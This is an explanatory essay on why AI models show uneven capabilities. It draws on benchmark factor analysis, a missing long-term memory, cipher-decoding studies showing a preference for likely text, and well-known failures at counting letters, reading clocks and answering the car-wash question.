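Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* in 2025. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This sum, the first component, accounted for about half of the variation. Every benchmark, from graduate-level science questions to programming, counted positively towards it, so it looks like a measure of general capability.

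The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest all came from OpenAI. The remaining components were small enough to be noise.

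Academic studies also find a strong common factor:

- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation.
- *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found one factor with almost 70%, and signs of up to two more.

These percentages may overstate how alike the tests are. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a data set that covers a long period will show high correlations. Similarly, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 2 to 12 because both increase with age. Epoch AI also had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the pattern look neater.

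A simple equation shows what such a factor can predict. Let $x_{mi}$ be the score of model $m$ on test $i$:

$$x_{mi} = c_i + \lambda_i g_m + e_{mi}$$

Here $g_m$ is the model's general capability, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the test score depends on it, $c_i$ is the average score on the test when $g$ is centered to have mean zero, and $e_{mi}$ is the part of the score the other terms don't explain. If $g$ explains most of the variation, a few test results are enough to estimate a model's scores on many other tests. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert a general capability score into an expected score on each benchmark.

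This helps predict low scores on tests that are hard for similar models, but it helps less with a weakness peculiar to one model, because that weakness is part of $e_{mi}$. Even if the common factor explains 75% of the variation on a test, the typical error is half as large as the typical difference between models, since $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$. If the factor explains half the variation, the typical error is 71% as large. And if $e_{mi}$ is mostly noise, studying its past values will not help predict where the next model will fall short.

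### What a common factor hides

Language models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still be jagged, although the ADeLe Team, the group behind the demand scales, argues that it is inconsistent to believe both. Krakauer (2026) explains in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities. Two abilities can be perfectly correlated across models even if every model is much better at one than the other, relative to people.

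In Family A of the invented table, for example, scores on all four tasks rise by 0.5 with each generation, so one factor explains all of the variation. Yet every generation is two standard deviations worse at planning than at mathematics. In a family like this, a strong common factor makes the weakness easier to predict, because planning will stay behind mathematics as long as the pattern holds.

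Factor analysis would not reveal that weakness, however, because it is based on differences between models. A weakness they all share is part of the test average $c_i$, which the analysis subtracts at the start. As the ADeLe Team notes, an ability that nearly all models have, or nearly all lack, will not show up as a factor. The factors can also change as new models appear. One analysis from 2023 found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), and another from the same year found only one.

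A skill that benchmarks rarely test is even easier to miss. In Zhou and colleagues' collection, most benchmarks required no spatial reasoning or modelling of other minds. Benchmark names are also an unreliable guide. The ADeLe Team checked 14 benchmarks and found that nine measured none of the abilities their designers had claimed. For instance, a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also required a lot of knowledge, so a model could score low because it lacked that knowledge or score high despite poor logic.

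Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why scores on different benchmarks rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

In a deep world, a neglected weakness should shrink as models improve in general, whereas in a contingent world it will last until a developer works to fix it. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's focus on programming agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. That was in 2025, and Claude's later work on the Riemann hypothesis does not settle the question, because Anthropic may have invested in mathematics since. Epoch AI suggests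 testing models on something unusual that they have not trained on, to see whether the scores still follow general capability. This is difficult because outsiders do not know what the models have trained on.

### A shared weakness: long-term memory

One way to find weaknesses that all models share is to test them on a list of human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this with ten abilities based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scored 100 would match a well-educated adult.

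| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Long-term memory storage is the ability to keep learning from recent experience. The sample tasks include recalling a shopping list, summarising the end of a novel draft the user shared the day before, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. GPT-5 scored 0 on this ability, although its total score was more than twice GPT-4's.

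The equal weights are open to criticism. Reynolds (2025) asks in *From Checklists to Clusters* whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent, however well it scores elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree, warning that a system with a total score of 90 but no memory storage would still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile.

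The way the models work explains the zero for memory storage. During training, a language model stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. In the usual design, the weights stop changing when training ends. During a conversation, the model can use whatever is in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. The next conversation starts with the same weights, and anything no longer in the context window is gone.

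This makes memory a leading candidate for a structural weakness. More training of the same kind would give the model more knowledge at release, but it still would not remember anything that happened afterwards. This weakness also makes it possible to predict particular failures with unusual confidence. For example, a model with fixed weights and no access to yesterday's conversation cannot recall a shopping list from it, except by a lucky guess.

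But a harness can save old conversations, search them, and add the relevant parts to the context window. Reynolds calls this faking persistence. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "contortion" that hides the underlying weakness, and they argue that very long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and do not work for tasks that build on days or weeks of experience. They suggest adding a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights during use.

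Whether such a module is necessary probably depends on what the model has to remember. Saved notes should be enough for a shopping list, and most of the sample tasks are similar. They may not be enough for a skill that people learn through weeks of practice and find hard to put into words. If so, only part of the weakness is structural. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that workarounds fail over longer periods, but they do not measure how soon.

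Their published scores also stop at GPT-5, so they do not show how much the systems of 2026 have improved. A fair comparison would test the same new model on both facts and skills, with fixed weights, with saved notes, and with weights that keep changing.

### Does one generation's profile predict the next?

In the table, GPT-4 scored 0 on reasoning, memory storage, vision and hearing. Of these, only memory storage was still at 0 for GPT-5, and reasoning had become its fourth-highest score. Across all ten abilities, the correlation between the two models' scores is 0.61, so the older profile partly predicted the newer one. But this is a single pair of models from one company, and ten scores are too few for a precise estimate.

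The reasons for the zeros were more informative than the scores. The version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues scored got zeros for vision and hearing because it could not process images or sound, and OpenAI later added both. Memory storage stayed at 0 because the weights still did not change during use.

Zhou and colleagues trained each forest on answers from the same model whose success it was meant to predict, so their forecasts do not answer the question. Anyone who wants forecasts for a new model must first run that model on the rated questions. In their supplement, they describe one method that does extend to new models, called observational scaling laws. It uses the amount of computation used in training to predict a new model's overall score on a benchmark, but not which questions the model will get wrong, and it works only if the model belongs to a family already in the data.

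There is also some evidence that a change in training can make an old profile misleading. Zhou and colleagues ranked the 19 ratings by how much they helped predict success in each family of models. The demand for logical reasoning ranked second for the Llama models, which had no special training in reasoning, but was not in the top ten for DeepSeek's reasoning models.

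## Cipher decoding: a weakness deduced from the training objective

Forecasts from benchmark profiles need a record of the model's past successes and failures. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) instead predicted language models' weaknesses from how developers train them, and then tested the predictions.

They call this the teleological approach, from *telos*, Greek for "goal", and illustrate it with birds. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and dig them up months later. They do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely much less on buried seeds. Someone who knew only how the two species feed could have guessed this. For an AI system, the corresponding facts are its training task, training data and architecture. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) explains that the training task is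 a good place to start because people chose the training objective and wrote it down, while much of what happens inside a model is obscure.

### Why likely answers have an advantage

Most of a language model's training consists of next-word prediction, also called autoregression. The model receives the beginning of a text, usually taken from the internet, and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Training then adjusts the model to give the actual next word a higher probability. A model that predicts well has learned which sequences of words are common.

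McCoy and colleagues expected this knowledge to interfere with tasks where it is irrelevant, such as decoding a cipher that allows only one right answer. Their argument uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

Here the input is the coded message and the output is a candidate answer. $P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})$ measures how well the candidate fits the code, and $P(\text{output})$ measures how common the candidate is as text. For a perfect decoder, every wrong answer has a fit of zero, so it doesn't matter how common the answers are. But neural networks rarely rule anything out completely, so a wrong answer usually has a fit slightly above zero, and a model can choose it if it is much more common than the right one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should look as if it calculated these two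 quantities, not that it actually does.

### A cipher worked by hand

The cipher known as rot-13 moves every letter 13 places forward in the alphabet, continuing from A after Z. Decoding moves each letter 13 places back, continuing from Z after A. Two sentences from the study, both questions about whether some people are building a bridge, differ only in their last word. One ends with "of their own" and the other with "of their owl". In rot-13, the last words are "bja" and "bjy".

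| Coded letter | Position | 13 places back | Decoded letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 2 | −11, so 15 | o |
| j | 10 | −3, so 23 | w |
| a | 1 | −12, so 14 | n |
| y | 25 | 12 | l |

The two words are equally easy for anyone who follows the rule. As an invented example, suppose a model confuses the codes for "n" and "l" once in 100 times and gives "own" 1,000 times the probability of "owl" at the end of this sentence. When the code is "bja", the letters and the context both favour "own". When it is "bjy", the letters favour "owl" by about 100 to 1, but the context favours "own" by 1,000 to 1, so the incorrect answer "own" is about 10 times as likely overall.

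If the model confuses the letters only once in 10,000 times, "owl" is about 10 times as likely as the more common word. The preference for common words is as strong as before, but it no longer determines the answer.

### What GPT-4 got wrong

McCoy and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including decoding messages written in rot-13. The probable messages were 100 sentences from a news site. To make the improbable ones, they replaced some words with unlikely words of the same length and shuffled the result, producing strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable messages and 13% of the improbable ones.

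The same thing happened with other tasks. GPT-4 put reversed sentences back in order 97% of the time when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 53% when it was a jumble. For translating from Pig Latin, a children's code that moves the first consonants of a word to its end and adds "-ay", the figures were 83% and 28%.

The "owl" sentence comes from a harder test. McCoy and colleagues replaced one word in each ordinary sentence with a similar but unlikely one, and predicted that the models would put the likely word back. Both models did this more often than they gave the right answer. GPT-4 turned "owl" into "own" and "otters" into "others". The theory predicted both that the models would tend to fail on these sentences and what they would write instead, which comes close to an instance-level prediction. GPT-4 could hardly decode text with a shift of 10, and some of its answers were famous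 quotations, including the opening of Hamlet's best-known speech, as one would expect from Bayes' rule when the code provides almost no guidance.

Difficulty with single letters would not explain why both models did worse on unlikely words than on likely words of the same length. The models take in text as chunks of several letters, which may make any task with single letters unfair to them, but both could spell at least 99.8% of 1,000 test words correctly.

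The theory has limits as a forecast. It predicts the direction of the effect but not its size, so it doesn't explain why the figure is 13% rather than 40%. McCoy and colleagues also chose tasks on which they expected the models to make errors, since a model that makes none can't show a pattern of errors. They predicted only that improbable cases, as a class, would be harder, not that models could never solve them, and they attached no date to the prediction.

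### Rare versions of common tasks

McCoy and colleagues also predicted from the training objective that models would do worse on rare tasks than on equally difficult common ones, because they had seen fewer examples. Shift ciphers are a good way to test this because all 25 shifts need the same skill, but people mostly write about three of them: 1 (the simplest example), 3 (the one Julius Caesar used) and 13 (the one internet forums use to hide spoilers). GPT-4 scored at least 50% on these three and below 3% on each of the other 22.

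| Task | Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Calculate with a given number | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

(The common calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.)

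Web pages mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both, scoring 82% and 80%. Reversing an order is therefore not difficult in itself. But frequency does not explain everything, because GPT-4 decoded shifts of 1 and 3 better than a shift of 13, which is by far the most common in web text. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the kind of document also matters, since forum posts use a shift of 13 without explaining it, while textbooks explain the smaller shifts.

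The probability of the input had a weaker effect, as was also predicted. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of the probable sentences in rot-13 and 11% of the improbable ones.

### A puzzle solver that fails the easiest puzzles

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so McCoy and colleagues had to estimate how common each task was from public collections of web text. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) avoided this problem by generating a dataset and training a small language model on it from scratch.

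The data came from the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame until they are in order. Bhatia turned boards and moves into a language of 17 symbols, one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop for "solved". An ordinary computer program solved a million randomly scrambled boards, and the model learned to predict the next symbol in those solutions, as larger models learn to predict the next word.

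It solved 99.9% of 3,000 new random boards, and on 2,996 of them it played exactly the teacher's moves. It can't have memorised the answers, because there are more than ten trillion possible boards.

Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from being solved. The model made several wrong moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed when the board was already solved and it only had to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so its confidence did not indicate that they were wrong.

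The cause is the training data. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training boards probably included none. Every solution passes through a nearly solved position, so the model did see such positions in training, but only after a long series of moves. It had learned to continue the teacher's solutions, which amounts to solving the puzzle when the board starts scrambled but not when it starts nearly solved.

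Anyone who knew how Bhatia made the training data could have predicted the failure, even though these boards look easiest by human standards. The failure is probably a training artifact, because adding enough nearly solved boards should remove it. The experiment shows how imitation can produce uneven skill, but not how much of the unevenness in frontier models comes from imitation, since those models learn from far more varied data and imitation is only part of their training.

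### How much did reasoning training change?

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the original tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers fell from 92% for the most probable messages to 47% for the least probable. It was much more accurate than GPT-4 at both ends of this range, but the drop was no smaller (45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4). The five older models in the comparison also did worse on all four tasks when the right answer was improbable.

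However, o1-preview scored similarly on the common and rare versions of all five tasks. For example, it scored 100% on forming acronyms from first letters and 99.9% on forming them from second letters. This could mean that it had no more trouble with rare tasks than with common ones, or that the tests had become too easy to show the difference.

The second possibility is a ceiling effect, in which the test is too easy to show a real difference in reliability. Suppose a model decodes one letter in 100,000 wrongly with a common cipher and one in 10,000 with a rare cipher. It will decode 99.96% and 99.6% of 40-letter messages without error, so it will probably get perfect scores with both ciphers on a test of 100 such messages. With 4,000-letter messages, the scores will be about 96% and 67%.

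McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1-preview was again better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It decoded ordinary sentences about equally well whether the cipher shifted letters by 13 or by 12, which is rarer, but it did worse with 12 when the sentences were less probable.

They also counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model produced while reasoning. In all four tasks, it used more tokens when the answer was improbable. For ciphers and acronyms, it also used far more on the rare version than on the common one, even though its accuracy was nearly the same. Token use differed little for the other three pairs. Some of the difficulty that had lowered accuracy in older models now led to longer reasoning instead.

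### Later tests, with and without code

GPT-4 and o1-preview are long out of date. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the original cipher test on a leading model of late 2026, but several studies from 2025 used similar tasks.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) compared how well models decoded real English words and nonsense words. GPT-4o, a model without reasoning training, decoded every real message with a shift of 3 but only 28% of the nonsense ones. With a shift of 9, the figures were 68% and 32%. Musawi and Lu think the model had memorised the coded forms of common words. A preference for likely text would produce the same gap, and the behaviour of two reasoning models fits that explanation better. Alibaba's QwQ-32B often decoded nonsense words correctly, rejected them because they were not English, and reached its token limit without giving an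 answer. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning showed similar doubts about the one coded message that Musawi and Lu gave it to decode, but it eventually gave the right answer.

*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,358 decoding problems in which they had to work out a cipher's rule from three examples. The best scores were 45% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 41% for o1. Models often replaced words with synonyms, which suggests that they decoded part of a message and guessed the rest from its meaning. When Li and colleagues added noise to the 40 most predictable messages, Claude's score on them dropped from 59% to 25%, and that of the smaller reasoning model o1-mini dropped from 24% to 6%.

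The evidence on rare ciphers is less consistent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 58% of the CipherBank messages in a cipher that Li and colleagues had designed themselves, so *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) goes too far in concluding that models can decrypt only the methods that occur in their training text. The model o1 also did better with Atbash, which reverses the alphabet, than with rot-13 (79% against 60%), although rot-13 is presumably more common.

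Running code removes most of the difficulty. Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o to write a program for the cipher and then give the answer. Its answers were no better than before, because it could not run the program. When Musawi and Lu ran the programs themselves, every one gave the right result, including for nonsense words and rare shifts. A harness that runs code would therefore have fixed this weakness in GPT-4o, a model released in 2024.

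Current models do much harder work with such tools. In September 2026, the engineer Carter Church gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an image of a coded letter from 1809 to one of Napoleon's generals. The code used 155 different signs, with several for each common letter of the alphabet, according to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*. The model searched the web and found a partial key that nobody had connected with this letter. It then wrote a solver and used it to work out the rest, as Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 217-year-old Napoleonic code in just six hours* reports. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a list of unsolved historical ciphers, told the news agency AFP that people had cracked most of them with AI since mid-September, in a story carried by The Straits Times as *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*.

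The preference for likely text may remain despite these successes. Someone who breaks an unknown cipher has to favour likely text, because a key is convincing only if it turns the signs into sensible language. The preference that turned "owl" into "own" therefore helps here. A test of the weakness needs a known rule and a message that makes no sense.

### Is the effect structural?

One reading is that the effect will last as long as developers build models on next-word prediction. Reasoning models still learn from large amounts of text, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that the preference could survive by influencing each step a model writes and by making the model choose the line of reasoning with the most plausible conclusion. QwQ-32B seems to have done the latter with nonsense words.

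*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) provides some indirect support for this reading. Ozelim and Zenil had models infer the rule behind short strings of bits, and compared the models' probabilities with exact ones calculated from 86 million small programs. Larger models gave more right answers, but their probabilities were no closer to the exact ones. However, the models were not told which standard applied, so a difference from the exact probabilities is not necessarily a mistake. The study also did not involve ciphers.

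The other reading is that, as developers do more reasoning training, the effect shrinks to a difference in how much computation the model needs. The "owl" example shows how this could happen, since a model that decodes letters reliably enough will get the right word even when that word is unlikely. Developers can also supply the missing practice. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100 programs that generate unlimited practice problems and check the answers, for use in reward-based training. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, a 2026 study of such training, used Caesar ciphers, word sorting and the reversal of word sequences from this collection, all close to tasks on which GPT-4 had struggled. Developers can therefore make a shift of 2 as common in training as they want.

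The weakness on rare tasks looks like a training artifact, because how often a task appears depends on the data. The preference for likely text looks more structural, because next-word prediction creates it whatever the texts are about. But reasoning training made the resulting errors much less frequent in o1-preview, and decoding with code avoids them altogether, so they would not reliably limit what an AI system can do.

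The best models of late 2026 probably decode short, improbable messages with few mistakes, even without code. It is unknown whether they still need more reasoning to decode improbable messages than probable ones. To find out, researchers would have to use long messages of random words, turn off the code tools, and count tokens as well as errors.

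## Letter counts, clocks and the car-wash question: simple tasks that models fail

McCoy and colleagues predicted the cipher errors before they tested for them, but most well-known AI failures were explained only after someone noticed a model getting an easy question wrong. Three of the best known are miscounting the r's in "strawberry", misreading a clock with hands, and advising someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash. A child could do all three tasks, but models fail at them for different reasons, and the reason affects what to expect from the next model.

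### Letters hidden inside tokens

Language models receive text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, rather than as letters. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and gives the model a number for each one. GPT-4o has about 200,000 different tokens, according to *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025). Working with single letters would require many more predictions per sentence, and each prediction takes a lot of computation. Giving every word its own token would require too many different tokens.

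*State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) notes that the word "strawberry" is typically split into the tokens "st", "raw" and "berry". To count the r's without spelling the word, a model must have learned that these tokens contain zero, one and two r's, and then add those numbers. With 26 letters and 200,000 tokens, there are about five million such facts, and ordinary text states very few of them. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) reports that most models still answered "two" in December 2024.

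This explanation also suggests which words should be hardest. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) proposes four measures of difficulty: the number of letters, the number of tokens, how many letters are repeats, and how many of the repeats fall in different tokens. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "unbelievable" into "un", "bel" and "ievable", so a model counting the e's has to find one in the second token and two in the third.

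Models can get around the problem by spelling out the word first. GPT-4 spelled nearly every test word correctly in the cipher study, so it had the information but could not reliably use it in a single step. The *Primer* recommends asking for a list of the letters in "strawberry" and then for the number of r's in it, which gave the right answer with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Once the model has written the letters separately, it can count them like any other items. The reasoning model o1-preview got the answer right without being asked to list the letters, but it took about 22 seconds.

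Spelling out the word did not always help. In an example from *State Stream Transformer*, a model wrote all ten letters correctly and still found only two r's. In another, from *The First Impression Problem* (2025), a reasoning model counted three, then wrote that it must be wrong because it remembered two, but eventually answered "three". The preference for likely text may also have contributed here, since so many web pages repeat the wrong answer.

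Developers fixed most letter-counting errors without giving models access to letters, although the weakness had seemed structural because the tokenizer is part of a model's architecture. Training in step-by-step reasoning helped models work around the tokenizer, and a harness that runs code avoids the problem completely, because a one-line program counts letters without error. A forecast based on the tokenizer alone would have identified the cause but overestimated how long the errors would last. The tokenizer probably still matters when a model must answer immediately without code, but there seem to be no published letter-counting scores for the leading models of late 2026.

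### Crossing lines and clock faces

Failures with pictures can begin earlier, with what the model takes in. Most models that accept pictures use an image encoder to turn each picture into numbers, which the language model processes along with the text.

*Vision language models are blind* (2024) tested these models on simple shapes. They did poorly at counting how often two lines crossed, so the next test used larger shapes, and the models had to say whether two filled circles overlapped. Their average accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. They made the most mistakes when the circles touched or nearly touched, but GPT-4o made some even when the gap was as wide as a circle's radius.

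The technologist Alek Safar launched ClockBench, a benchmark with 180 clocks and 720 questions, in September 2025. He made the clocks from scratch so that they would not overlap with training data, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. Models have to read the time, say whether a clock shows a possible time, add or subtract time, turn a hand by a given angle, and convert between time zones.

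| Reported | Best model | Its accuracy | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Best of 11 models | 13.3% | 89.1% |
| Later leaderboard | Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct | 39.4% | 90.7% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 High | About 50% | 90.1% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 66.7% | 90.7% |

The April figure comes from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, as summarised by Agarwal (2026) in *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time*. The September 2026 figure, the newest available, comes from Illingworth (2026) in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*. In one year, the gap between the best model and people shrank from 76 percentage points to 24. At the launch, the best model's typical error was an hour, compared with three minutes for people.

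At first, reasoning did not help models read clocks. On the older leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 High, which reasons at length, scored 11.1%. Similarly, the ordinary version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored 39.4% and the "Thinking" version 14.4%. ClockBench suggests that the task may require reasoning about the image itself rather than a verbal description of it. In 2026, the two leading models both used high reasoning settings, so a forecast that reasoning models would stay bad at clocks would have failed within months.

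### Why clocks are hard to read

Fu, González and colleagues (2025), in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, suspect that one reason models misread clocks is that their training data includes too few clocks showing different times. They gave GPT-4.1 extra training on clocks and then tested it on other kinds of clocks. The model improved, but there were limits to how well it could generalise.

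The clock pictures that do exist are mostly alike, because watch advertisements nearly always show 10:10. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 image generators for pictures of three clocks. When the request did not mention a time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. When it gave a time in digits for each clock, the 20 current models drew all three correctly in only 34% of the images. Adding a description of the hands and a drawing of the correct dial to the request raised this to 75%.

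A study of clock drawing also produced evidence about clock reading. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to draw clocks showing any requested time. They checked the drawings with GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and ItsAboutTime, a small network that only reads clocks. The table shows how often each of the three read both hands as being within 6 degrees of the requested time.

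| Reader | Quarter hours (such as 7:15) | Times between the five-minute marks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 71.8% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1% | 46.7% |
| ItsAboutTime | 77.7% | 77.6% |

Some of the errors occurred because the generator did not always draw the requested time. But the drawings of unusual times were probably no worse than the others, since the small reader did equally well on both sets. The two general models did much worse on the unusual times.

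Rounding explains part of the drop. Six degrees is one minute on the minute hand, so a model that rounds 7:13 to 7:15 fails. But if the minutes were evenly spread, rounding every answer to the nearest five minutes would add only about 5 degrees to the average error over both hands. The error rose by 6.7 degrees for GPT-5.6 and 9.6 degrees for Claude Opus 5. This fits the idea that the models have mostly seen clocks at common times, although Güzelant and colleagues did not set out to test it.

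The small clock reader also shows that an ordinary image network can learn the task from enough varied examples. *It's About Time* (2021) used a program to generate artificial clocks because labelled photographs were lacking. The network handled many styles of real clock, but it could still confuse the hands when they were about the same length.

Other researchers blame the image encoder, which would mean the information is missing before the language model starts work. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested this with pictures altered so that the number of things to count differed from the familiar number. The team trained probes, small networks that predict the count from the model's internal state at each stage of processing. When two Qwen models gave the familiar but wrong number, a probe had favoured the correct number at an earlier stage in 50% of cases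 for the smaller model and 62% for the larger one. In at least half of these failures, therefore, the encoder had captured the correct count and later processing replaced it with the expected one.

A blog post, *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* (2026), separates the causes further with experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. The first experiment used a single pointer on a half-circle of letters. Opus named the right letter in all 185 trials when the pointer's tip reached the letters, but was right only 51% of the time when the pointer was three-quarters as long. With the shorter pointer, some of its answers were nearly at the opposite end of the scale. A clock's hour hand also usually stops short of the numbers.

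With two long hands on the clock, Sonnet and Opus still each read only 29 of 50 correctly, because they often confused the hands. Making the hour hand red and the minute hand blue raised the scores to 43 for Sonnet and 38 for Opus. Most of the remaining errors involved an hour hand close to the next number, as when the models read 7:45 as 8:45. The models could state the rule for such cases but did not apply it. When the prompt included the rule, they read 11:40 correctly every time but began to read 1:15 as 12:15. Overall, Sonnet got slightly worse and Opus slightly better.

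These experiments used only ten clock settings, so the percentages are rough. The results still make it unlikely that one defect explains all the errors. A better encoder might help with short hands, but the mistake at 7:45 persisted when the hands were long and had different colours.

Tests of other visual skills give conflicting evidence about how long such weaknesses will last. Scale Labs and the startup Elorian tested 25 models on things people grasp at a glance, such as whether a car will fit through a gap. GPT-6 Astra did best with 53.6%, while people scored 93.1%, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026). Scale Labs attributed 94% of the errors to perception and 5% to logic, found that longer reasoning did not help, and concluded that the models' architecture limits them. But classifying the errors does not show how to fix them,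 and better training data might also improve perception.

Models also improved quickly at another visual task. Epoch AI showed them photographs of wrongly assembled Ikea furniture, along with the instructions, and asked them to find the mistake. The best score rose from 28% in November 2025 to 80% in September 2026, according to *让 AI 学会“挑刺”* from the Chinese news site IT之家. The models could zoom in on the pictures and run code. GPT-6 Astra had the top score in this test as well, so "bad at vision" is too broad a description to predict much about that model.

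Illingworth argues that the clock gap shrank because each clock has a right answer and anyone can generate labelled examples, so a benchmark gave developers something to train on. Illingworth offers no evidence that developers did this, but the small reader's success makes it plausible. For clocks, the evidence favours a training artifact over a structural weakness. The cause is less clear for judgments such as who in a room holds power, where labelled examples are harder to make.

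### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The company Opper AI then tested 53 models, and only five consistently gave the right answer.

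*BrainBench* (2026), a collection of brainteasers, suggests that models fail the car-wash question because they have learned to associate short distances with walking and don't apply their knowledge of cars. Models averaged 40% on its questions of this kind. Neither tokens nor vision can explain the failure, since the question is in plain text and the models have learned that washing a car requires a car.

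Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how the two considerations compete. For open models, researchers can read off the probability of each answer, so Li and colleagues calculated a score for seven of them:

$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

A positive score means the model is more likely to choose walking. Six of the seven models had positive scores on all six wordings of the car-wash question, with averages from 2.2 (odds of about 9 to 1 in favour of walking) to 13.8 (about a million to 1).

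Li and colleagues then varied the distance $d$ from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the results with a question about going to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near. A model that treated the car as essential would favour driving to the car wash at every distance. Instead, the scores for both questions fell in much the same way as the distance grew:

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

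The shift $\delta$ was between −2.0 and −10.1. The need to bring the car therefore pushed every model towards driving, but only by a roughly fixed amount, which a short distance could outweigh. The six failing models switched to driving at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right answer about the car wash, but only because it had little preference for walking anywhere. Its score for walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away was just 0.9, so a shift of about −2.5 was enough to make it favour driving by roughly 5 to 1.

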